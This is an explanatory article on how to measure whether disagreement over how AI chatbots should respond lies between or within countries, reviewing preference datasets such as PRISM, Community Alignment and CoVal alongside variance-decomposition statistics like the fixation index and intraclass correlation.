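# Disagreement within and between countries over how AI chatbots should respond

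## What it means to split disagreement within and between countries

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer many questions that have no single right answer, and their users disagree about which answers are good. People in one country tend to want different answers from people in another, but people within the same country also disagree. Statisticians have a standard way of measuring how much of the disagreement is between countries and how much is within them.

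*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" as an illustration. One reply might wish the user strength from their faith, while another might leave religion out and say that healing takes time. Some people would prefer the first reply and some the second. If you had to guess which one a stranger would prefer, and knew only what country they live in, how much would that help?

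For ordinary requests, countries differ less than one might expect in how people want chatbots to respond. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts covered everyday uses such as travel tips and help with writing, and many of the replies leaned either towards religion and tradition or towards secular reasoning. People's preferences between these two varied widely within each country, but in much the same way across all five. The World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, does find differences between countries on this dimension, with questions that include how important God is in a person's life and whether abortion is justifiable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too unpolitical to bring out the national differences.

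The choice of questions also mattered in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of how closely Europeans' survey answers match those of language models. On one set of questions, country alone explained at least as much of the variation as 15 personal traits combined. On another set, it explained much less for several families of models.

### How researchers find out what people want

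The simplest method is to show people several replies and have them pick one. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, with four replies to each. Two replies leaned towards opposite values, a third balanced the two, and Meta's Llama model wrote the fourth without any instruction about values. Researchers call the replies candidate responses and the people who judge them raters. A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate responses and raters' judgments.

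If people choose only their favorite of four replies, a reply that nearly everyone likes second best would look like a failure. Ranking all four avoids this problem. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices.

Rankings still don't show how much more a person likes one reply than another. Ratings do, and PRISM, a large preference dataset, collects both ratings and choices. A participant writes an opening prompt, up to four language models answer it, and the participant scores every answer before choosing one model to continue with. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), the chosen responses scored 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1. However, a generous person and a strict person can give different scores to a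 reply they like equally well.

None of these methods records what people liked about a reply. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked OpenAI's participants to rate criteria for a good reply, from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and let them add their own. For a prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, raters on average favored presenting arguments for and against, and opposed any hint that poorer people are lazy. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, no single reply could meet every criterion with a positive rating. One such criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context.

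Researchers can also ask people about chatbots in general instead of showing them candidate responses. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), covers seven rounds of a recurring international survey, with more than 6,000 participants across 70 countries. In one round, 36.3% of 1,023 respondents said they had experienced moments when an AI seemed truly conscious or understanding. CIP's research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes this question as one of the sharpest cultural divides in the data, with people in Arabic-speaking regions rejecting the idea of AI consciousness and people in Southern European regions open to it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who gave their views, before and after discussing the matter, on how chatbots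 should interact with people.

Surveys are a cheap way to measure people's views on general principles. But a person can endorse a principle and still dislike the reply that follows from it. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how general attitudes translate into preferences between specific replies.

Small changes in the question can matter too. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave 200 people from five countries scenarios in which a local custom clashes with a personal preference, such as a guest who would rather not take off their shoes at a host's home. Each participant said both what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians favored personal preference more often when saying what they would do than when saying what was appropriate, while Americans and South Africans favored it less often. These gaps were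 modest, but a researcher who asked only one of the two questions would get a somewhat different picture of how the countries differ.

In the same study, "country" can mean where a scene takes place or where a participant comes from. The scene's country was the strongest predictor of whether participants sided with the custom, ahead of the participant's own. That finding is about differences between scenarios, but the question of whether disagreement about chatbots follows borders is about differences between raters from different countries.

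### Why developers and governments care about borders

A developer has to choose its chatbot's default, which is what the chatbot does when the user has given no instruction. If most disagreement were between countries, the developer could satisfy many more people by giving each country its own default (national tailoring). If most of it is within countries, a national default would still suit some citizens and annoy others, and the developer might do better to fit the chatbot to each user's preferences (individual tailoring). OpenAI says its survey found "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone".

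Few countries can build a leading AI model themselves, and OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports that governments consistently ask for systems they can adapt to their own context, not just translate. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes the local curriculum. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* describes talks about a version for the United Arab Emirates and interprets them as part of a broader shift towards products shaped by local laws, culture and politics. A government that asks for a chatbot with its nation's values assumes that its people share values that set them apart from people in other countries. Researchers can measure how far this is true.

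### Splitting the variance

The measurement starts from variance, which is a number for how widely answers spread around their average. Take each person's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. For a yes-or-no question, count yes as 1 and no as 0, so that the average is simply the proportion p who say yes. Then a fraction p of people sit at a distance of 1 − p from the average, and the remaining 1 − p sit at a distance of p. The variance is

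p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when people split evenly.

Now group the people by country. A person's distance from the overall average has two pieces: the distance from their own country's average, plus the distance of that country's average from the overall one. If you square this sum and average it over everybody, the product of the two pieces drops out, because the distances above and below a country's own average cancel. That leaves

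total variance = within-country variance + between-country variance

Within-country variance is the variance of people's answers around their own country's average. Between-country variance is the variance of the country averages around the overall average. The between-country share is the between-country variance divided by the total variance.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people in each of two countries whether a chatbot should mention faith when it comforts someone who is grieving, and 60 people in country A and 40 in country B say yes. Across both countries, 100 of the 200 people say yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each country is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each country's proportion of yes answers is 0.1 away from the overall proportion of 0.5, so the between-country variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The two parts add up to the total of 0.25. Differences between the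 countries therefore account for 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance, and differences among people in the same country account for the other 96%.

When 60% of people in one country and 40% in the other choose an answer, the between-country share of the variance is 4%. That seems much smaller than the 20-point gap because variance squares distances. If the gap is g and the two countries are placed evenly around 50%, each country's average is g/2 from the middle, and the between-country variance is g²/4. The total variance is still 1/4, so the between-country share is g². The table below shows this share for three gaps, along with the answer to the guessing game with the stranger and the chance that two people picked at random disagree.

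| Yes in A and B | Gap | Between-country share | Correct guesses if you know the country | Two people from the same country disagree | Two people from different countries disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 4% | 60% | 48% | 52% |
| 70% and 30% | 40 points | 16% | 70% | 42% | 58% |
| 80% and 20% | 60 points | 36% | 80% | 32% | 68% |

Without knowing a person's country, you would guess their answer correctly half the time. When the between-country share of the variance is 4%, knowing the country lets you guess correctly for 60 people in 100, which is useful but still leaves you wrong about 40. In the first row, for example, an American would disagree with 52% of foreigners and 48% of other Americans, a difference they would hardly notice in conversation. Even when the gap between countries is 60 points, which is very large for opinion research, nearly two thirds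 of the variance is within countries.

*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) shows how a similar problem arose in psychology. The average effect of psychotherapy was a correlation of 0.32, which critics could dismiss as "only 10% of the variance", yet it amounts to raising the success rate from 34% to 66%. The gap-squared rule applies here too, since the gap is 32 points around 50% and 0.32 squared is about 0.10. Rosenthal argued that a small share of variance can go with a difference that matters a great deal to patients. Likewise, a small share of variance between countries doesn't prove that they have similar views on chatbots. People in the same country may also disagree with each other, even when its average visibly differs from another country's.

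The split into two parts works for any number of countries and for ratings as well as yes-or-no answers. The gap-squared rule works only for yes-or-no answers from two countries of equal weight, with one country's percentage as far above 50% as the other's is below. Real data come from many countries and from samples of uneven size, so researchers usually estimate the share with a statistical model.

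### What the share leaves open

The share does not show whether the majority differs between countries. If 90% of people say yes in one country and 70% in the other, the gap is still 20 points and the between-country variance is still 0.01, as in the 60/40 example. But the total variance falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the share rises to about 6%, even though most people in both countries now want the same thing. Conversely, two countries at 51% and 49% have opposite majorities and a share of 0.04%. Anyone choosing a default therefore needs each country's average as well as the share.

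A between-country share also doesn't explain why people differ. Suppose that 70% of younger people and 30% of older people say yes, in both countries alike. If three quarters of the people in country A are young and three quarters of those in country B are old, then 60% say yes in A and 40% in B. The share is 4%, as before, even though nationality itself doesn't influence anybody's answer. Differences in religion or schooling could produce the same pattern. A country is also a rough stand-in for a culture, as Borah and colleagues acknowledge, since most countries contain several linguistic, ethnic and regional communities. Disagreement between those communities counts as within-country variance, even when it is cultural. Rater noise, the part of a rating that would change if the same person judged the same response again, also counts as within-country variance, although it isn't disagreement.

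The shares of disagreement within and between countries don't settle what a chatbot should do. After its survey, OpenAI changed some of its rules for how its models should behave but did not adopt other changes the public wanted, on grounds of principle or feasibility. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which contains these rules, adapting ChatGPT to a country may never override a principle that ranks above a "guideline", except to comply with the law. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of its facts. If 80% of one country and 20% of another wanted to hear that their side was blameless in an old war, the between-country share would be 36%, but under this rule users in both countries should still get the same account of the war.

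## Choosing preference data that can show disagreement

To calculate a between-country share, researchers need judgments from people in several countries, and even a very large preference dataset may not include them. HH, which Anthropic released in 2022, has 169,352 comparisons between replies. But Zhang and colleagues note that only 115 people made these comparisons, and that the data don't show who made which. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that the 28 people who did most of this work all lived in the United States.

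A suitable dataset needs several countries, enough people in each, the same prompts judged by many people, and candidate responses that really differ.

A dataset needs to cover several countries to show how much countries differ in general. Data from two countries can only show how far apart those two are, and even five countries give only a rough idea of the general variation. Suppose a researcher drew five countries at random, knew each country's average exactly, and could assume that country averages follow a bell curve. The 95% confidence interval for the between-country variance would still run from about a third of the estimate to about eight times it.

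**The data needs enough people in each country.** If people in every country split 50/50 on a question, the true between-country share is zero. But a researcher who asks 10 people in each country will, by chance, find six yes answers in some countries and four in others. With n people in each of many countries, these chance differences make up about 1/n of the variance, which is 10% with 10 people per country and 1% with 100. A true share of 4%, as in the 60/40 example, would be hard to detect with only 10 people per country. Statistical models can subtract the expected chance variation, but they can't remove the uncertainty.

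To show whether two groups disagree, a dataset needs both groups to rate replies to the same prompts. If Brazilians rate replies about football and Germans rate replies about taxes, any difference in their ratings might come from the topics rather than from their preferences.

**Replies that really differ.** People can't express a preference for a kind of reply that they never see.

### PRISM has many countries but few shared prompts

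Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They talked to 21 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words, but replies averaged 89 words.

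The participants come from 75 countries, but most of those countries have too few participants to compare. Nine countries account for 72% of the participants, and the United States and the United Kingdom alone account for 42%. Only nine participants were born in India and four in China, and more than 20 countries have a single participant each. Kirk and colleagues therefore mostly compare regions, but these comparisons can also be misleading, since 94% of their Middle Eastern participants come from Israel. Only the American and British samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

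To see how much small samples matter, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the 21 models by each group's preferences. The rankings varied so much that the top 10 models were hard to tell apart. In PRISM, only the United States and the United Kingdom have at least 100 participants.

A bigger problem is that participants chose their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. The topics people chose depended partly on where they were from. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Discussions of gun laws came from Americans, and discussions of Brexit and Scottish independence came from Britons.

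Differences in how models rank between countries can reflect what people talked about as well as which replies they prefer. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and badly in open-topic ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. If people in one country discuss controversial topics more often, Zephyr will seem more popular there, even if people everywhere would give the same reply the same score. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among African participants than among participants overall. African participants may like its style more, or they may have asked questions that it answered well.

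The mixing may not be severe, because people from many backgrounds discussed most topics. After accounting for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that only 11% of the possible links between a personal trait and a topic were statistically significant. However, this doesn't show that the questions within a topic were equally easy to answer.

A researcher could avoid the problem by using only prompts that several people happened to write, but there are few of them. Fourteen participants, half of them religious, asked whether God exists, but Kirk and colleagues found only 273 groups of near-identical prompts among the 8,011 opening prompts, with fewer than four prompts each on average. Two or more people scored exactly the same prompt and reply in just 40 cases.

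In those 40 cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average, on a scale from 1 to 100. When two models gave one participant the same reply word for word, the participant's own scores were only 6 points apart. This suggests that rater noise is small compared with the differences between people, although the comparison probably understates the noise because participants saw the two copies together and could easily give them matching scores. Not all the differences between people reflect their values. Eight participants saw the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. They probably used the scale differently rather than disagreeing that strongly about a greeting.

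Kirk and colleagues also report a regression with an R² of 0.06, meaning that its predictors explain 6% of the variance in scores. A reader might take this for the share that comes from people's nationality and other traits, but none of those were among the predictors. All seven describe the text of the reply:

- how long it is
- whether it has line breaks
- whether it contains a list
- whether it ends with a question
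- whether the model refuses the request
- whether the model points out that it is an AI without opinions
- whether the model mentions its own name or maker

For instance, a refusal lowered the score by 9 points and a list raised it by 7. The other 94% of the variance includes any differences between countries, so we can't tell from the regression whether those differences account for a large or small share.

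PRISM offers some evidence of disagreement within a country. Suppose an American participant sees a reply from the model that Americans chose most often, along with replies from three other models picked at random. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the participant would choose the popular model's reply 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The other 55% of the time, the participant would choose one of the other three replies. Some of this variation comes from differences in taste and some from differences in what people asked.

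### What happens when the replies are too similar

Researchers usually produce candidate responses by running the same prompt several times, with one language model or several. Because a model picks each word partly at random, the responses differ in wording, but they often lean towards the same values.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating replies to their 60 everyday prompts in sets of four and checking which values each set covered. On average across models, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards religion and tradition. Only 30% contained one that leaned towards what the World Values Survey calls survival values, which put economic and physical security ahead of individual autonomy. Raising the temperature, which makes the wording more random, didn't reliably make the values more varied.

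This can greatly distort the between-country share. Suppose that whenever a set contains a religious reply, 80% of people in country A choose it and 20% of people in country B do. If every set contains such a reply, the between-country share is 36%. If only 15% of sets do, people in country A choose a religious reply 12% of the time and people in country B 3% of the time. The between-country variance is then 0.045² ≈ 0.002 and the total variance is 0.075 × 0.925 ≈ 0.069, so the share is only 3%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

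| Sets that contain a religious reply | Religious reply chosen in A | Religious reply chosen in B | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 60% | 48% | 12% | 15% |
| 15% | 12% | 3% | 3% |

Similar replies also hide disagreement within each country. When all four replies are secular, a religious person and an atheist in the same country both have to choose a secular reply, so the data will not show that they wanted different things. They may choose by length or layout, or more or less at random. Random choices add rater noise, which makes the between-country share look even smaller. Hitzig and colleagues found a related pattern when they scored replies on how well they met criteria that raters had written. When two replies scored nearly the same, the scores predicted people's choices only slightly better than a coin flip, and the predictions improved as the gap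 grew.

Zhang and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which one reply of a given kind makes further replies of that kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. In the example above, going from 15% to 60% would raise the measured between-country share from 3% to 15%.

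Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on PRISM's prompts by having an AI judge choose the reply closest to a given value, such as tradition, and then training models on those choices. When the judge chose among PRISM's original replies, the trained models barely moved towards the value and beat the untrained ones only about half the time. When it chose among replies that a single model had deliberately made different, the trained models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose in both cases, so the difference must come from the replies. PRISM's replies came from 21 models but still gave participants little choice between values, so the dataset probably understates disagreement within and between countries.

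One drawback of making replies differ on purpose is that the choice of differences influences which disagreements appear. A choice between religious and secular replies might divide countries more than a choice between short and long ones. The replies may also differ more sharply than any that people see in ordinary use. A between-country share from such data describes disagreement about what chatbots could say, and users might disagree less about the replies they actually get.

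### Meta's survey and the Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used deliberately different replies in both their five-country survey and a larger dataset called Community Alignment.

The polling company YouGov matched the survey's national samples to each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Professionals translated the prompts and replies into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw a third of the prompts, so about 5,000 people judged each one. If the five samples were equally large, about 1,000 people in each country judged each prompt, which is enough to measure a country's average to within about three percentage points.

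The researchers curated three of the four replies to each prompt by hand, the two opposing ones and the balanced one. Most of the prompts were about secular versus traditional values or self-expression versus survival values. The rest concerned gender roles or the individual versus the group. A participant got 1 point for choosing the secular reply, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one, and their score on that dimension was the average. The researchers scored self-expression versus survival the same way. Overall, scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial number of people leaned each way on both dimensions.

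Part of this wide spread is due to chance. The two main dimensions cover 70% of the prompts, so a person's score on one of them is based on about seven choices if the prompts were evenly divided. If people picked one of the three curated replies at random each time, 95% of them would have scores between about 0.2 and 0.8. A between-country share calculated from the individual scores is therefore likely to be too low. The country averages are much more reliable because chance differences largely cancel out across thousands of people.

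Zhang and colleagues also compared the people they surveyed with chatbots. They gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which values the replies leaned towards. In English, nearly all the models favored secular and self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest score any model got on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% preferred, on average, replies that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's.

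This 41% describes a gap between people and models, not the share of chatbot replies that people like. Its main limitation for studying disagreement between countries is that it could be the same whether people in different countries had identical preferences or very different ones. Zhang and colleagues also left out every case in which a participant chose Llama's reply, although in those cases the participant evidently liked a chatbot's default reply. The result depends on language too. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them became more traditional.

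Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. The typical participant had 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to separate someone's lasting preferences from noise. Participants explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. For the first turn of each conversation, one model wrote three deliberately different replies, and Llama's default reply was the fourth.

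At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment. If they were split evenly across five countries, that would be only two people per country, so researchers need to combine many prompts to compare countries. They should also use only the opening prompts, which Zhang and colleagues set in advance, because participants wrote all the later ones. The participants were a convenience sample from a data-labeling platform. Zhang and colleagues selected 2,215 of them to form groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Unlike the survey samples, these groups don't match the population on education or region.

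### OpenAI's study of shared preferences

OpenAI's collective alignment study covered more countries but far fewer people. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, which leaves fewer than 40 people on average for each of the other 18 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their native language. In a country where few people read English, those who do are likely to be more educated and more familiar with foreign media than the general public. If English readers in different countries are more alike than the general populations of those countries, the study would understate differences between countries.

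The prompts and replies are better suited to the question. OpenAI wrote prompts on which people could reasonably disagree, instead of having participants write their own. According to OpenAI's first report, three of the four replies to each prompt represented different opinions on how best to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Hitzig and colleagues instead say that a model listed several views of the ideal answer and then wrote replies to match, from which the researchers drew four at random. In both accounts, participants could choose between different points of view.

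OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with the rules in its Model Spec. It had GPT-5 Thinking use these rules to rank the same replies that people had ranked, and people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had also learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect what people generally like rather than the rules. The average also doesn't show whether agreement differs between countries, since it could be 80% in every country, or 90% in some and 70% in others.

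OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them for future research. Other researchers could study that disagreement using the CoVal dataset, which contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for good replies. On average, about 17 people contributed to each prompt. If a third of them were American, that would be five or six Americans and about 11 people from all other countries combined. Researchers could compare Americans with everyone else by combining many prompts, but they couldn't say much about any other single country.

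They would also need to use the full version of the dataset, CoVal-full, which keeps the conflicting criteria. CoVal-core keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen because they are popular and don't conflict, so it leaves out most of the disagreement. However, when a participant added a criterion of their own, nobody else rated it, so nobody knows how many others would have agreed.

In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to predict how 982 people would rank new replies. The predictions matched the group's combined ranking for about 75% of reply pairs, but matched individuals' rankings for only a little over 60%. Individuals are harder to predict because they disagree with each other and their judgments contain noise. The three replies to each prompt were also quite similar, since two were rewrites of the third.

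### Which dataset to use

The five-country survey is the strongest of these sources for estimating what share of disagreement is between countries, but it covers few countries and only a particular set of value conflicts. Community Alignment has many more prompts and more data per person, though its sample is less representative. PRISM and CoVal include more countries but have too few people in most of them.

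The table below compares the datasets in which people chose between, scored or ranked chatbot replies. It leaves out the Global Dialogues survey, which collects opinions about AI in general, and the DICES and D3CODE datasets, which contain judgments about whether content is unsafe or offensive.

| Dataset | Countries | People per country | Same prompts judged by many people? | Replies that really differ? |
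|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | About 300 each from the US and UK, under 100 from any other country | Rarely, since participants wrote their own | Little difference in values |
| Five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues | 5 | About 3,000 on average | Yes, about 5,000 people per prompt | Yes, along chosen value dimensions |
| Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues | 5 | About 700 on average | Partly, with at least 10 people for 2,582 prompts | Yes, for opening prompts |
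| CoVal, from Hitzig and colleagues | 19 | About a third of 1,000 in the US, under 40 on average elsewhere | Partly, about 17 people per prompt | Yes, written from different viewpoints |

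## Calculating the between-country share

Researchers can calculate the between-country share from published percentages with a few lines of arithmetic. For ratings of chatbot replies, they need a statistical model that separates differences between countries from differences between raters, prompts and replies.

### Published percentages

Polling companies often publish only the percentage of people in each country who gave a certain answer. For a yes-or-no question, that is enough. Write p_c for the proportion of people in country c who say yes, and p for the average of these proportions across countries. The between-country share is

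F = (variance of the p_c) / p(1 − p)

F is the between-country variance divided by the total variance of yes-or-no answers. Population geneticists call F the fixation index and use it to measure how much the frequency of a gene variant differs between populations.

Suppose that in five countries 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% of people want a chatbot to mention faith when it comforts someone. The average is 50%, and the squared distances from it are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04. Their average is 0.02, so F is 0.02 / 0.25, or 8%.

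Small samples add chance variation. Researchers can remove it by subtracting the average of p_c(1 − p_c)/n, where n is the number of people asked in country c. With 100 people per country, this average is 0.0023 here, and subtracting it lowers F from 8% to about 7%.

### Individual answers to one survey question

Researchers who have each person's answer can use a random-intercept model, which also works for answers on a scale:

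y_ic = μ + u_c + e_ic

Here y_ic is the answer of person i in country c, and μ is the overall average. The term u_c is the distance of country c's average from μ, and e_ic is the distance of the person's answer from their country's average. "Intercept" refers to the separate starting point that each country gets, and "random" means that the model treats the countries as draws from a larger set. If σ²_u is the variance of the country terms and σ²_e the variance of the personal ones, the intraclass correlation is

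ICC = σ²_u / (σ²_u + σ²_e)

It is called a correlation because it equals the correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same country.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) give an example with real data in *Beyond Killer Robots*, though it concerns military AI, not chatbots. They asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale, then averaged each person's ratings. The country variance was 0.079 and the ICC was 0.048, which implies a within-country variance of about 1.57. Taking the square roots of the two variances puts a typical country's average about 0.3 points from the overall average, and a typical person's average rating about 1.25 points from their country's average.

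The ICC and the fixation index (F) can differ even when the samples are huge. For the five countries above, F is 8% but the ICC is about 10%. For the two countries at 60% and 40%, F is 4% and the ICC is almost 8%. They differ because F describes only the countries in the data, while the ICC estimates the share for the larger set they came from. The averages of a few countries usually lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the larger set, so the model corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared distances by the number of countries minus one. With dozens of countries, the difference is small.

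Researchers should calculate the between-country share from a model without age, attitudes or other predictors. When Jungherr and colleagues added personal attitudes and demographic traits, the country variance fell from 0.079 to 0.041. This helps explain why countries differ, but an ICC from this model would describe differences between countries among people with similar attitudes and traits. It could also be higher than the original ICC, because predictors reduce the within-country variance too. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) gives an example using simulated data on how many eggs beetles lay, in which adding predictors raised the share of variance between populations from 25% to 31%.

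### Yes-or-no answers on the latent scale

Many researchers analyze yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a yes instead of its probability:

log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = μ + u_c

This equation has no personal term, so the within-country variance has to come from somewhere else. The usual solution is to imagine that everyone has a hidden leaning and says yes when it is above zero. Within each country, the hidden leanings follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The latent-scale ICC is then

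latent ICC = σ²_u / (σ²_u + π²/3)

where σ²_u is now the variance of the countries' log-odds.

For answers that split roughly evenly, the latent ICC is only slightly higher than the raw share. In the 60/40 example, it is 4.8% if we take the variance of just those two countries, as the fixation index does. For rare answers, the latent ICC can be far higher than the raw share. If 10% of people say yes in one country and 2% in the other, the raw share is 2.8% and the latent ICC is 18%. The two countries are far apart on the latent scale because the odds of a yes are more than five times as high in one as in the other. But most people in both countries say no, so knowing someone's country does little to help predict their answer.

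Nakagawa and colleagues roughly convert the latent ICC to the scale of the actual answers by replacing π²/3 with 1/(p(1 − p)). This gives about 4% for both examples, which is right for 60/40 and somewhat too high for 10/2. In their simulated data on beetle color, the latent ICC was 22.6% and the converted ICC was 19.5%.

The raw scale is usually better for choosing a chatbot's default, because it describes the answers people actually give. *How to Measure the Reliability of Tasks in Experimental Psychology* argues similarly for using an ordinary model on right-or-wrong answers, since researchers mostly go on to use the percentage correct. The latent scale is more helpful for comparing a question that nearly everyone answers the same way with one that divides people evenly.

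### Ratings of chatbot replies

In a survey question, each person gives one answer. In a preference dataset, each rater judges many replies and many raters judge each reply, so a score depends on both. A model for such data is called crossed:

y_ik = μ + α_c + β_i + γ_q + δ_k + θ_ck + e_ik

Here y_ik is the score that rater i, from country c, gives to response k, which answers prompt q.

| Term | What it measures |
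|---|---|
| μ | The average of all scores |
| α_c | How much higher or lower people in country c score replies in general |
| β_i | How much higher or lower rater i scores replies than other people in the same country |
| γ_q | How well replies to prompt q score in general |
| δ_k | How well response k scores compared with other replies to the same prompt |
| θ_ck | How much more or less people in country c like response k than the terms above predict |
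| e_ik | Everything else, including rater i's own taste and noise |

The country-by-response term, θ_ck, captures different preferences. The country average, α_c, may show only that people in one country give higher scores. The table below shows average scores for two replies to a grieving person.

| | Reply that mentions faith | Secular reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous scoring: country A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
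| Generous scoring: country B | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Different preferences: country A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Different preferences: country B | 40 | 80 | 60 |

In the top half, the countries' averages are 20 points apart, but people in both countries prefer the reply that mentions faith by the same amount, so one default would suit both and θ_ck is zero. In the bottom half, the averages are identical but the countries prefer opposite replies. All of the difference is in θ_ck, which is 20 points above or below zero in every cell. Comparing only the country averages therefore doesn't show whether the countries prefer different replies.

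It is possible that α_c reflects something real, such as people in country A liking chatbots more. Even so, it adds the same amount to every reply and can't help a developer choose between them. The share of disagreement about replies is therefore

σ²_θ / (σ²_θ + σ²_e)

where σ²_θ and σ²_e are the variances of θ_ck and e_ik. This leaves out the variances of prompts and responses, because they measure what people agree on. If a dataset contains some terrible replies that everyone scores near zero, the total variance goes up although nobody disagrees more than before. When the variance between responses is as large as everything else combined, including it in the denominator halves the share.

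*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) fitted a simpler crossed model to more than 100,000 judgments of whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The 252 raters, from the United States and India, judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. Differences in how strict raters were and in how unsafe conversations seemed to everyone explained 59% of the variance on a latent scale. A little over half of that 59% came from the conversations. The between-country share would therefore be much lower if calculated from the total variance than if calculated from disagreement about particular replies.

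The model has no term for a group's reaction to a particular conversation, and an example from Homan and colleagues shows what this leaves out. A user writes that they want to look for the lynching tree, and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters who judged this conversation, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Across all conversations, race by itself made no clear difference to ratings. Both groups lived in the United States, but countries could also differ widely on particular replies in ways that cancel out in the averages. Homan and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

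Estimating θ_ck requires several people from each country to score the same response, which rarely happens in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues suggest that future analyses of PRISM separate the effects of participant, model and conversation. A researcher could then replace the country-by-response term with a country-by-model term, to show whether people in one country like a certain model more than people in other countries do. Part of that difference could still come from the topics people chose.

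A country-by-prompt term is also worth adding when the data allow it. If people in one country score every reply about alcohol low, they may dislike the topic without wanting a different answer. Without the extra term, θ_ck would include this dislike.

### Separating taste from noise

The leftover term e_ik mixes two things that matter in very different ways:

e_ik = s_ik + n_ik

Here s_ik is rater i's stable taste for response k, which would recur if they judged it again, and n_ik is rater noise, which makes the between-country share look smaller.

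Suppose the variance of scores is 1.00 after removing raters' general generosity and the general quality of replies, with 0.05 coming from the country-by-response term, 0.35 from stable personal taste and 0.60 from noise. The raw between-country share is 0.05 / 1.00, or 5%. Excluding noise leaves 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40 as stable disagreement, and country accounts for 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%, of that.

To separate a rater's taste (s_ik) from noise (n_ik), researchers need the same people to judge the same replies more than once. A rater who scores a reply 20 points lower than expected may dislike it or may have read it carelessly, and researchers can't tell which from one score. Comparing two raters doesn't help, since their disagreement could also come from taste or noise.

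If judgments are repeated, we can correct the raw share by dividing it by the correlation between the two rounds of scores, after removing general generosity and quality. In the example, 40% of the variance would recur, so the correlation would be 0.40 and the corrected share would be 5% / 0.40 = 12.5%. If the correlation were 0.80, the corrected share would be only 6.25%. Without repeated judgments, we can't tell how much a raw share of 5% understates the role of country.

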